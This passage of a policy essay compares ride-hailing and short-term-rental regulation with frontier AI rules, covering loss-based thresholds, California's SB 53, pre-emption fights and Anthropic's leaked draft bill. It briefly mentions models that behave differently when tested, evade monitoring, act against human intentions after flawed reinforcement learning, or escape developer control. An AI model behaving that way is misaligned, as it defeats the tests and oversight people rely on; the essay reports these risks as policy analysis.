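Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's models using AECI scores, where higher is better. The approximate loss figures, where lower is better, come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

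| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

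Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily raise its measured loss, without weakening the finished model, by changing how it trains or how it formats the evaluation. OpenAI, for example, measures loss on text from its own codebase. A developer under a limit based on that measure could move some code out of pretraining and teach it in a later stage. Its loss on code would rise, but the finished model might program just as well.

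This makes K, the cost of staying on the lighter side of the line, close to zero, so on Kaplan's account loss is more like Uber's utilization rate than training compute. A regulator could remove one method by doing its own loss measurements on text that developers had never seen, but it could not stop a developer from choosing a training recipe whose model scores badly at that stage and catches up later.

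His remaining objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more work into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are scored simulated tasks, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents (凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026)). Anthropic also warned that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026)).

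These objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers. His measures cover what loss leaves out, but the developer still runs the tests. METR noted that the benchmarks behind AECI are increasingly saturated. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only how quickly losses fall.

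Kaplan linked his measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait for some time after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. The trigger is the end of a training run, so no one has to judge what the model can do to apply it. A company could still argue about when training ended. But METR found that Anthropic records the date on which each internal model becomes available to most employees, and a date like that is easier to check than an estimate of 1.97.

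### When the company holds the evidence

Aslam and Farrar could describe Uber's treatment of drivers because they had experienced it. Spanish labour inspectors could interview Glovo's riders, and Portland's inspectors could order a ride. No outsider has comparable knowledge of an unreleased model. Some of the developer's employees do, but speaking out can put their jobs at risk. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but by then the company has already made the decision that the trigger was meant to govern.

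| Question | Employment status | Safety framework under SB 53 | EU designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | Legislatures and courts | The developer | The EU's legislators |
| Who holds the evidence? | The company and its workers | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can demand it |
| Who can start a case? | Workers, unions or inspectors | Only the Attorney General, for penalties | The Commission, including after a warning from its scientific panel |
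| Who decides? | A tribunal or court | The developer, unless the state sues | The Commission |

SB 53 also gives courts less basis for looking past a company's wording than employment law did in Uber's case. The judges in that case set aside the written contract and asked whom employment law was meant to protect. A Californian court that set aside OpenAI's framework would have no other standard to apply, because SB 53 takes the level of protection from the framework itself. The court could ask only what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept the promise. The framework's wording, which OpenAI chooses, therefore matters far more than the wording of Uber's contract did.

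A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, so even an honest developer can get a reassuring result from a dangerous model.

If a framework makes safeguards depend on an ability that the developer cannot reliably measure, a legislature could follow the employment presumptions and treat the model as having that ability until the developer shows otherwise. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to apply its safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, since it had only proxy tests for autonomy. However, some harmless models would carry safeguards they did not need, and some releases would be delayed. Courts could also interpret an ambiguous framework against the company that wrote it, as they often do with standard contracts. That would give developers a reason to write clearly before a release.

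Neither change would help if nobody outside the company could see the evidence. METR found a problem in its review of the August report because its staff could compare the public version with the private one. The outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under a White House accord may be able to do the same. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so the Attorney General could also ask for it and compare the two.

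## Rewriting the rule instead of avoiding it

OpenAI could have amended its safety framework without anyone's permission before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. To change a statute, a company has to win over a legislature or the voters. Ride-hailing companies were very good at this, and the laws they obtained have outlasted most of their workarounds.

### Cities, states and Austin

The companies followed much the same sequence in city after city. They launched without a permit, or under a licence meant for another service, and quickly signed up riders and drivers. When officials moved against them, they asked those riders and drivers to object. If the city held firm, they went to the state legislature, which could override the city.

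In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, backed a cap on the number of for-hire cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed riders long waits or no cars and invited them to email the city council. The city shelved the cap within days and did not adopt one until 2018.

Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing law in 2014. By 2018, 41 states had overridden some or all of their cities' powers over the industry, according to a count by the National Employment Law Project and the Partnership for Working Families, both of which opposed these laws. A typical law set insurance requirements, let companies run their own background checks, and stopped cities from adding licences or fees. Overriding a lower government's rules in this way is called pre-emption. It has a respectable justification here, because a driver in a large metropolitan area may cross a dozen municipal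 boundaries in a day. But it also took power from the governments that had been most willing to regulate the companies.

Uber and Lyft lost a public vote in Austin, Texas, but still got the rule they wanted. In December 2015, the city council voted to require fingerprint checks for drivers. The companies forced a referendum and spent more than $8 million on it, many times what their opponents had. On 7 May 2016, 56 per cent of voters sided with the council. Both companies shut down in the city two days later, leaving about 10,000 drivers without work on their apps.

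Several smaller apps that accepted fingerprinting, including the local non-profit RideAustin, filled much of the gap. This showed that the city's rule was workable, at least for companies that didn't have to consider other cities. Uber and Lyft lobbied the state legislature instead, and on 29 May 2017 Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that put ride-hailing under a state agency, required no fingerprints and cancelled the local rules. Both companies returned that day, and the apps that had replaced them have since closed.

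### Proposition 22

California's legislature had passed AB5, so the gig companies appealed to voters instead. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and two other delivery companies put about $205 million into the campaign for Proposition 22, then a record for a Californian ballot measure. Unions and other opponents raised about $20 million. Uber also showed campaign messages to drivers and riders whenever they opened its app. The measure passed on 3 November 2020 with 58.6 per cent of the vote.

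The money was well spent. Barclays analysts estimated in 2019 that employing drivers in California would cost Uber and Lyft about $800 million a year combined, so the whole campaign cost about as much as three months of their compliance. Uber's shares rose about 14 per cent the day after the vote.

Proposition 22 makes app-based drivers contractors as long as the company lets them choose their hours, refuse requests and work for rivals. In exchange, drivers get a minimum of 120 per cent of the local minimum wage plus, initially, 30 cents per mile. They also get accident insurance and, if they work enough hours, money towards health insurance. The guarantee covers only engaged time, which runs from accepting a request to completing it. The measure also stops cities from setting their own pay rules for these drivers, and the legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority.

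Leaving out waiting time makes a large difference. Suppose a driver in 2021, when the state minimum wage was $14, was logged in for ten hours, was engaged for six of them, and drove 150 miles, 90 of them engaged. The company had to make sure the driver received at least

(6 × $16.80) + (90 × $0.30) = $127.80

The hourly rate depends on how one counts the hours and the cost of the car.

| Method | Guaranteed pay per hour |
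|---|---|
| Engaged hours only, no car costs | $21.30 |
| All logged-in hours, no car costs | $12.78 |
| All logged-in hours, car costs of 25 cents a mile | $9.03 |
| All logged-in hours, the tax authority's 56 cents a mile | $4.38 |

These choices explain most of the disagreement between studies. Before the vote, Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that the guarantee was worth $5.64 an hour. A consultancy working for the Yes campaign forecast average pay of more than $25. The two figures are not fully comparable, since a driver can earn more than the guarantee, but the industry's figures also tend to leave out waiting time and most of the cost of the car.

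Two later studies used drivers' records. A 2022 study by the research and advocacy group PolicyLink and a drivers' organisation put median pay at $6.20 an hour after expenses, but it had data from only 55 drivers. A 2024 Berkeley study used trip records from more than 1,000 drivers in five metropolitan areas, some outside California. Californian ride-hailing drivers in its data earned about $7 an hour after expenses, or about $9 with tips. Uber objects to counting waiting time because a driver may have two apps open at once or may not want the next job. That is a fair criticism of any figure that counts every logged-in minute as work, but the Berkeley estimate would reach the minimum wage only if nearly all of the waiting time were excluded.

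A group of drivers and the Service Employees International Union challenged the measure in court. They argued that the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work, so voters could not take drivers out of it. A trial judge agreed in 2021 and struck the measure down. An appeal court reversed most of that ruling in 2023, and on 25 July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld drivers' contractor status, holding that voters share the legislature's power to make law on workers' compensation. That autumn the news site CalMatters reported that no state agency was actively enforcing the pay guarantee.

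### Courts, unions and other governments

The companies tried to repeat Proposition 22 in Massachusetts, but in 2022 the state's highest court removed their measure from the ballot because it combined unrelated questions. Two years later Uber and Lyft settled the state attorney general's lawsuit for $175 million and agreed to pay drivers at least $32.50 for each engaged hour, while drivers remained contractors. Voters then gave drivers the right to unionise.

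Unions also recovered some ground in California, where Governor Newsom signed a law in October 2025 that lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively while remaining contractors. The companies dropped their opposition as part of a deal that also cut the insurance they had to carry.

In 2015, Airbnb spent about $8 million and defeated a proposed limit on short-term rentals in San Francisco. Four years later, it spent about $4 million in Jersey City but lost the vote by more than two to one.

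The method also required a friendlier authority above the hostile one. British drivers won in the country's highest court, and Parliament did not reverse the ruling. Above Spain's national government, the EU also adopted a presumption of employment. For a company operating in dozens of countries, a win in one did not settle the rules in the others.

### How the state AI thresholds moved

AI developers have mostly not had to redesign anything to stay under a state threshold, because legislators changed the thresholds before they applied. California's compute figure stayed at 10^26 FLOP throughout the passage of SB 53, but the provisions around it changed twice in two months. The table draws on the Assembly privacy committee's analyses from July and September 2025.

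| Provision | Bill on 8 July 2025 | As the committee passed it | After the September amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed for the heavier duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can update the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after a yearly report from the Department of Technology |
| Yearly outside audits | No | From 2030 | No |
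| Maximum penalty | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee itself introduced the revenue test, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The September changes addressed opponents' concerns. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless amended. The committee's list of changes does not identify which group wanted each change. Anthropic and a coalition of unions and safety groups supported the bill.

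Not every change favoured the industry. The July bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the September version lowered that to 50. The amendments also barred cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models, just as the industry wanted Congress to bar California from writing its own.

There is a good case for the higher revenue line. It is hard to name a company that had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and earned between $100 million and $500 million, so raising the line probably excused few existing developers, if any. The change mainly helped later entrants that raise a lot of money before they sell much. The drawback is that one of these entrants could have a very capable model and too few staff working on safety, and the state would receive no framework from it.

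Taking away the Attorney General's power probably mattered more. The case for doing so is that a developer planning a training run needs to know which rules will apply when the run finishes, and that it is awkward for the official who sues companies to decide which companies he can sue. The July bill had tried to provide legal certainty by requiring the Attorney General to consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law would cover them, and by barring him from adding poorly resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new statute.

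That safeguard would not have protected Anthropic, which is neither. If the Attorney General had kept the power, he could have written a rule covering the strong Claude models below 10^26 FLOP as soon as January 2027. Now the Department of Technology can only recommend such a rule, and a bill the legislature passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature had passed it. The June 2025 version prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule California never adopted. Industry groups and investors campaigned against the bill, and in December Governor Hochul proposed replacing most of its text with California's, arguing mainly that the two states' laws should be consistent. In the negotiations, the legislature gave up the release ban, the higher penalties and the distillation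 clause. The sponsors accepted the deal because Hochul could otherwise have vetoed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while calling for a federal law.

The same thing had happened in Brussels. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral, which had lobbied hard. The December compromise kept binding rules but reserved the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Mistral's models at the time were probably below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

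### Pre-emption in Congress

Uber got Texas to override city rules, and AI developers and their investors have also sought a federal law that would override state rules. Congress has moved away from the idea.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | States could not enforce them for ten years | Senate removed the clause, 99 votes to 1 |
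| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | National standards would replace state frontier laws | Trahan later revised it |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws would survive | Pending |

President Trump tried to bypass Congress in December 2025 with an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois went ahead with their AI laws.

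The June 2026 draft offered more in return for pre-emption than the budget bill had. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed it (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules and base duties on a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

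The main argument for pre-emption is that states would otherwise create a patchwork of laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that such patchworks have proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies in the United States. The evidence for frontier models is weak so far, because California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds and nearly the same definitions. That evidence would be stronger if states diverged. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to have independent evaluators assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months, three times as often as Illinois's audits.

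Opponents of pre-emption reply that nobody should give up working state laws for a federal law that does less. Tom Perriello, a former Democratic congressman, reported that working people he met on the campaign trail were wary of pre-emption (Perriello (2026), in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*). A candidate's conversations are weak evidence about public opinion, but legislators have moved in the same direction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the absence of pre-emption from all three December bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

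Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now proposes a federal minimum that states may exceed, instead of a ceiling (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). But any bill will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the administration to favour light rules. Supporters of pre-emption therefore have some bargaining power, since the White House could refuse to sign a bill that doesn't pre-empt state laws.

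### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's own attempt to write a federal law drew criticism from both sides. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft covered models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, but gave the government narrow powers over them.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Commerce Department seek to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would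 check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the findings. The bill would preempt state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the low compute threshold. He wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November he added that small developers would find the costs harder to absorb than the leading laboratories would, which could give the leaders an advantage (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

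Sacks is right that a fixed cost falls hardest on small firms. His "eventually" is also fair, because if the price of compute falls by 30 per cent a year, a 10^25 FLOP run that costs $21 million in 2026 will cost about $5 million in 2030. His comparison with the frontier is weaker. EconoTimes puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line, but four days after his remarks Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26.

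The remaining disagreement is about what a threshold is for. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a start-up will be able to match a 2026 model trained on 10^27 FLOP with 10^25 FLOP in a little over two and a half years. People who think such a model is dangerous in itself will want the law to cover the start-up, while those who think the danger comes from a model being ahead of everyone else's defences will not. In the meantime, a revenue test like California's would answer much of Sacks's objection.

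Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which also required outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would not defer to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving it available.

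The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim thought the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

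Anthropic first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then conceded that the wording on pre-emption was not precise enough and promised to revise it, in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). In the reply, Cimino said Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft had taken its damage and casualty figures from California law. He also said courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused.

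Mowshowitz accepted that the power could be abused but thought the government must be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court, since some AI accidents could not be undone. He added that the government already does this without a formal procedure, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

The draft's low threshold would have covered more of Anthropic's own models, but its other terms determined how much of a burden coverage would be. In the earlier inequality, B, the burden of being above the threshold, stays small when a strict threshold is paired with weak government powers. Anthropic's draft would have brought its models under federal law while making it unlikely that the government could ever block one.

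### Users, money and the threat to leave

AI companies have far more users than Uber had in 2016, but those users have less reason to defend them. Riders in Austin lost a service overnight, and riders in New York saw a fake map illustrating the cars they would lose. A chatbot keeps working when its developer has to publish a safety framework. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 per cent of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. Users might defend a company against a rule that withdrew a popular model, but probably not against one that delayed a model nobody had used yet.

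Frontier AI companies also can't count on their employees to lobby for them. Uber could tell voters, with some justification, that many of its drivers wanted to remain contractors, but some of the most prominent warnings about frontier models have come from the staff of the companies that build them.

Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. By February 2026 Meta had committed about $65 million to state elections. These sums would make little sense if the backers expected only disclosure laws that cost them a few million dollars a year. They look more like an attempt to prevent approval rules, liability and more state laws.

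The AI industry is also divided over regulation, whereas Uber and Lyft were united over Proposition 22. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic has also split from Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. When a company claims that a rule is impossible to follow, legislators can now ask a competitor that disagrees.

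Some AI companies have threatened to leave the EU or have partly left it. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its open models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta gave those models away, so withholding them lost it little revenue. If a company that sells subscriptions left, it would lose its European customers to any rival that stayed.

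Leaving an American state would be harder still. A company that wanted to escape all three state laws would have to turn away customers in California, New York and Illinois, which together have about a fifth of the country's population. Uber could leave Austin for a year because it operated in hundreds of other cities and the Texas legislature was willing to overrule Austin.

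## Licences, registration and duties on intermediaries

Uber could leave Austin, but hosts in New York City could not move their flats. The city struggled to find out which flats people were illegally renting to tourists. Airbnb gave guests the exact address only after they had booked. It showed only the host's first name, which could be false, and paid into any bank account the host chose. Inspectors mostly waited for neighbours to complain and then visited in person.

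New York City received 11,934 complaints about illegal short-term rentals from 2017 to 2021 and issued about 15,000 violations, according to Hell Gate's *NYC’s Airbnb Law Has Thinned Out Listings*. There were an estimated 60,000 illegal listings in 2018, so even if every violation had permanently removed a different listing, the city would have removed only a quarter of them. Airbnb earned a fee on each booking, legal or not, so it had little reason to check. Before Airbnb began collecting occupancy taxes, hosts had paid them on at most about 3.5 per cent of Airbnb bookings.

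### Two crackdowns in Manhattan

*Platform, Anonymity, and Illegal Actors* (Jia and Wagman, 2018) studies two attempts in New York to pursue hosts more aggressively. In November 2015 the city's mayor announced $10 million for enforcement, so that inspectors could look for illegal rentals themselves, for instance by making fake bookings to learn an address. In October 2016 the state banned people from advertising whole flats in most apartment buildings for stays of less than 30 days, so inspectors no longer had to prove that a guest had stayed. Fines rose from $1,000 for a first offence to $7,500 for repeat offences.

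Jia and Wagman used roughly monthly snapshots of Manhattan's Airbnb listings from August 2015 to August 2017. They could not see which hosts were breaking the law, so they looked for the effects that withdrawing illegal flats should have on prices and vacancies. They compared whole homes and private rooms with shared rooms, which were generally legal and unlikely to interest inspectors.

| Event | Whole homes | Private rooms |
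|---|---|---|
| Mayor's $10 million, November 2015 | Prices up about 9%, vacancies down 5–6% | Prices down 6%, vacancies up 3% |
| State advertising ban, October 2016 | Prices up 13%, vacancies down nearly 4% | Prices down 6%, vacancies up 3–4% |

Vacancies among whole flats fell, which suggests that some hosts withdrew and left the others with less competition. If hosts had only raised prices to cover the risk of a fine, guests would have booked less and vacancies would have risen. Vacancies among private rooms rose, so some hosts had probably split their flats into separate room listings, which inspectors rarely checked.

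From the fourth month after the state law, whole homes still cost 11 to 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have. But the number of whole-home listings dipped after each event, then recovered, and was roughly unchanged overall, although Jia and Wagman (2020), the published version, reports a negative effect. A whole home cost about $220 a night on average, so a 13 per cent rise earned the hosts who stayed an extra $29 a night, enough to recover a first fine in 35 nights.

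The second estimate may partly reflect a change in Airbnb's own rules. On 1 November 2016, eleven days after the governor signed the state law, Airbnb limited hosts in New York and San Francisco to one home each, which could also have removed whole homes from the market. Jia and Wagman repeated the comparison with San Francisco as the control and still found a price rise of 11 to 12 per cent, so Airbnb's policy probably explains little of it.

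In *Study Warns Against “Whac-A-Mole Enforcement” of Airbnb Listings*, Wagman told Lewis that cities should set rules and work with the platforms to get hosts to follow them.

### Making the platform check

San Francisco and several other cities went further and imposed an intermediary duty, which requires a company to check that the people using its service comply with the rules. Platforms objected that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The cities responded by regulating bookings instead of advertisements.

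San Francisco had required hosts to register since 2015, but most ignored the rule. In 2016 the city made platforms liable for taking bookings for unregistered homes. Airbnb sued, failed to persuade a federal judge to block the ordinance, and settled in May 2017. It agreed to collect registration details from hosts and remove listings without them. Listings fell by about half when the final deadline passed in January 2018. Some of the removed listings were probably dormant, so bookings may have fallen less. The duty on hosts had barely changed since 2015, but they could no longer use Airbnb without registering.

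Santa Monica barred platforms from completing bookings for homes that were not on the city's register. Airbnb and its competitor HomeAway sued, and in March 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the city. The judges held that Section 230 did not protect the platforms from the ordinance, because it only required them to check each booking request against the register before taking payment, and did not require them to monitor or remove what hosts wrote.

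Chicago offers the best evidence on whether the law or the platform's cooperation made the difference, because the two came nine months apart. Its June 2016 ordinance required registration, limited the number of short-term rentals in each building and added a 4 per cent tax. From March 2017, Airbnb sent the city regular data on its listings. Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024), in *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compared Chicago with Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles until May 2018.

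In the first nine months the ordinance had no detectable effect on the number of active listings. After the city began receiving the data, the number fell by 16.9 per cent, leaving it 16.4 per cent lower than it would have been without the ordinance. New listings fell by 26.4 per cent. Casual hosts had begun to leave as soon as the law passed, but professional hosts, those with three or more properties, waited until the city had the data. Some of the professionals then switched to stays of 31 days or more, which the ordinance did not cover.

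The data feed is the more likely explanation, because Chicago's listings began to fall just before it started, while those in the other three cities kept growing. But four cities are too few for much statistical certainty, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinance's effect might have grown with time even without the feed.

Chicago's version also had a loophole, because hosts could register through the platform and keep operating while their application was pending. In December 2020, more than four years after the law passed, 53.2 per cent of listings were registered and another 34.4 per cent were pending. Chicago closed the loophole in June 2021 by making hosts apply directly to the city and barring platforms from listing unapproved homes. By September 2023, only 1.8 per cent of listings were pending.

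The value of Airbnb bookings fell by 22 per cent for casual hosts and 30.5 per cent for professionals. Jin and colleagues estimate that the city's tax revenue from short-term rentals therefore fell by 9.5 per cent, despite the new surcharge. Hotels gained no measurable revenue.

### New York's Local Law 18

New York City's Local Law 18 requires short-term rental hosts to register with the city's enforcement office, and booking sites to verify the registration before processing payment for any booking. The city adopted the law in early 2022, and Airbnb sued, calling it a de facto ban. A state judge dismissed the case in August 2023, and the law took effect on 5 September, according to The Real Deal. Older rules already required the host to live in the home and be present during the stay, and allowed only two paying guests.

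The effect was immediate. Hell Gate cites counts by Inside Airbnb, a project that collects data from Airbnb's public pages.

| Airbnb listings in New York City | August 2023 | January 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays under 30 days | 21,785 | 4,525 | −79% |
| Stays of 30 days or more | 21,797 | 35,194 | +61% |
| Total | 43,582 | 39,719 | −9% |

Many hosts switched to rentals of 30 days or more, which faced lighter rules. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish*, a post on the blog datastream, traced the listings the law affected and found that by January 2024, 42 per cent had become 30-night rentals and 44 per cent had left Airbnb. Another 7 per cent had become private rooms, and 7 per cent were still offering short stays, some of them legally because they were in buildings licensed as hotels.

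Whether the switch to 30 days was arbitrage depends on the guest. A host who sells a 30-day booking to a tourist who leaves after a week has changed only the paperwork, whereas letting a furnished flat to a nurse on a three-month contract is a different business, because the nurse would otherwise need another home in the city. Listing counts don't distinguish between these two kinds of let.

Some hosts also relabelled their listings, as in Jia and Wagman's study. Murray Cox, who runs Inside Airbnb, found 265 listings that had changed from whole homes to rooms, and more than 300 others that were registered as short-term rentals while still advertising a whole home, which the law forbids. Both numbers are far smaller than the fall of 17,000. In *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*, published in September 2026, the New York City Office of Special Enforcement reported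 more than 3,500 registered hosts and the first 17 revocations, all for false statements in applications. Its director, Christian Klossner, said the law had cut illegal rentals to a number that inspectors could handle directly.

Some visitors went to New Jersey instead. Demand for short-term rentals in February 2024 was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier in Jersey City and 35 per cent higher in Hoboken, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Jersey cashes in on New York forcing residents to check out*. The Bergen Record (2024) reported that the number of listings there had not yet risen. The blog datastream estimated that by mid-2026 activity in Jersey City and Newark was up 241 per cent since the law, worth about $45 million a year to hosts. That is about 15 per cent of its $290 million estimate of what New York's short-term rentals used to earn, though some of the growth would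 have happened anyway.

Airbnb has not persuaded the city to relax the law. In March 2026 the company asked for a two-month pause during the football World Cup, and the City Council refused. In December Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration rejected another appeal from Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, according to Chu (2026), *Mamdani’s admin shuts down Airbnb CEO’s comeback push*.

### The dispute over rents

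The law's supporters wanted to return flats to residents and lower rents, but the evidence that it did either is much weaker, and much of it comes from interested parties. Researchers at McGill University estimated in 2018 that Airbnb had raised New York rents by 1.4 per cent over three years, in a report partly funded by a hotel workers' union. Their research group, UPGO, forecast that stronger enforcement would return 8,700 homes to the market. Clemson University's *Two Ph.D. students published* (2025) summarises a study which found that the hotel industry was central to the campaign for the restrictions and outspent home-sharing platforms on political contributions.

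Airbnb cites its own figures against New York City's short-term rental law. Its *NYC sees record rents, hotel rates as short-term rental law continues* says that median rent in Manhattan had risen 4.1 per cent since the law took effect. Its *NYC's rules one year later* says that hotel prices rose 7.4 per cent in the first year, against 2.1 per cent nationally. *Special interests vs. the public interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2025), which Airbnb commissioned, also blames strict rules for higher hotel prices. The national benchmark makes the hotel figure informative, but the rent figure has no benchmark, so it cannot show what rents would have been without the law.

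datastream compared rents in neighbourhoods that had many Airbnbs with rents in those that had few. Its best estimate is that the law saved a typical renter $52 a year, but the range runs from a saving of $175 to an extra cost of $71. The data are asking rents, and the author is anonymous. Still, a small effect is what one would expect. Short-term rentals made up 0.59 per cent of the city's rental homes, and if every one had gone to a permanent tenant, the gain would have equalled about five months of normal building.

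Results elsewhere are mixed. Rents in Irvine, California, fell 3 per cent within two years of a ban. Santa Monica lost about 60 per cent of its whole-home listings, with no detectable change in rents. *Airbnb and Rental Markets*, by Duso, Michelsen and colleagues, found that rents in Berlin responded much more when the city removed flats available to tourists for most of the year than when it removed those available only occasionally. New York's law removed both kinds, but many of the full-time rentals only moved to 30-day stays. The city's next housing survey, due in early 2027, will give the first broad measurement.

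### The EU's shared data

An EU regulation that has applied since 20 May 2026 gives European cities a version of Chicago's data feed. Countries do not have to register hosts, but any country that wants the platforms' data must offer an online registration system that gives each home its own number. Platforms must show that number on the listing, make random checks and send the authorities monthly figures for each home, including its address and the nights booked. Authorities can suspend a number and order platforms to remove the listing.

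The registration number lets a city add up one home's bookings across several websites, which it needs to do to enforce a night cap. Unlike in New York, platforms do not have to check every booking against the register, so some false numbers will get through until a random check or a city official finds them. There is not yet a full year of data on how many hosts comply.

### London's licence

London could put pressure on Uber without having its data, because Uber could not legally operate there without a licence. A private-hire operator must satisfy Transport for London (TfL) that it is "fit and proper". A full licence lasts five years. When TfL refused to renew Uber's in 2017, partly over Greyball, Uber could keep operating while it appealed.

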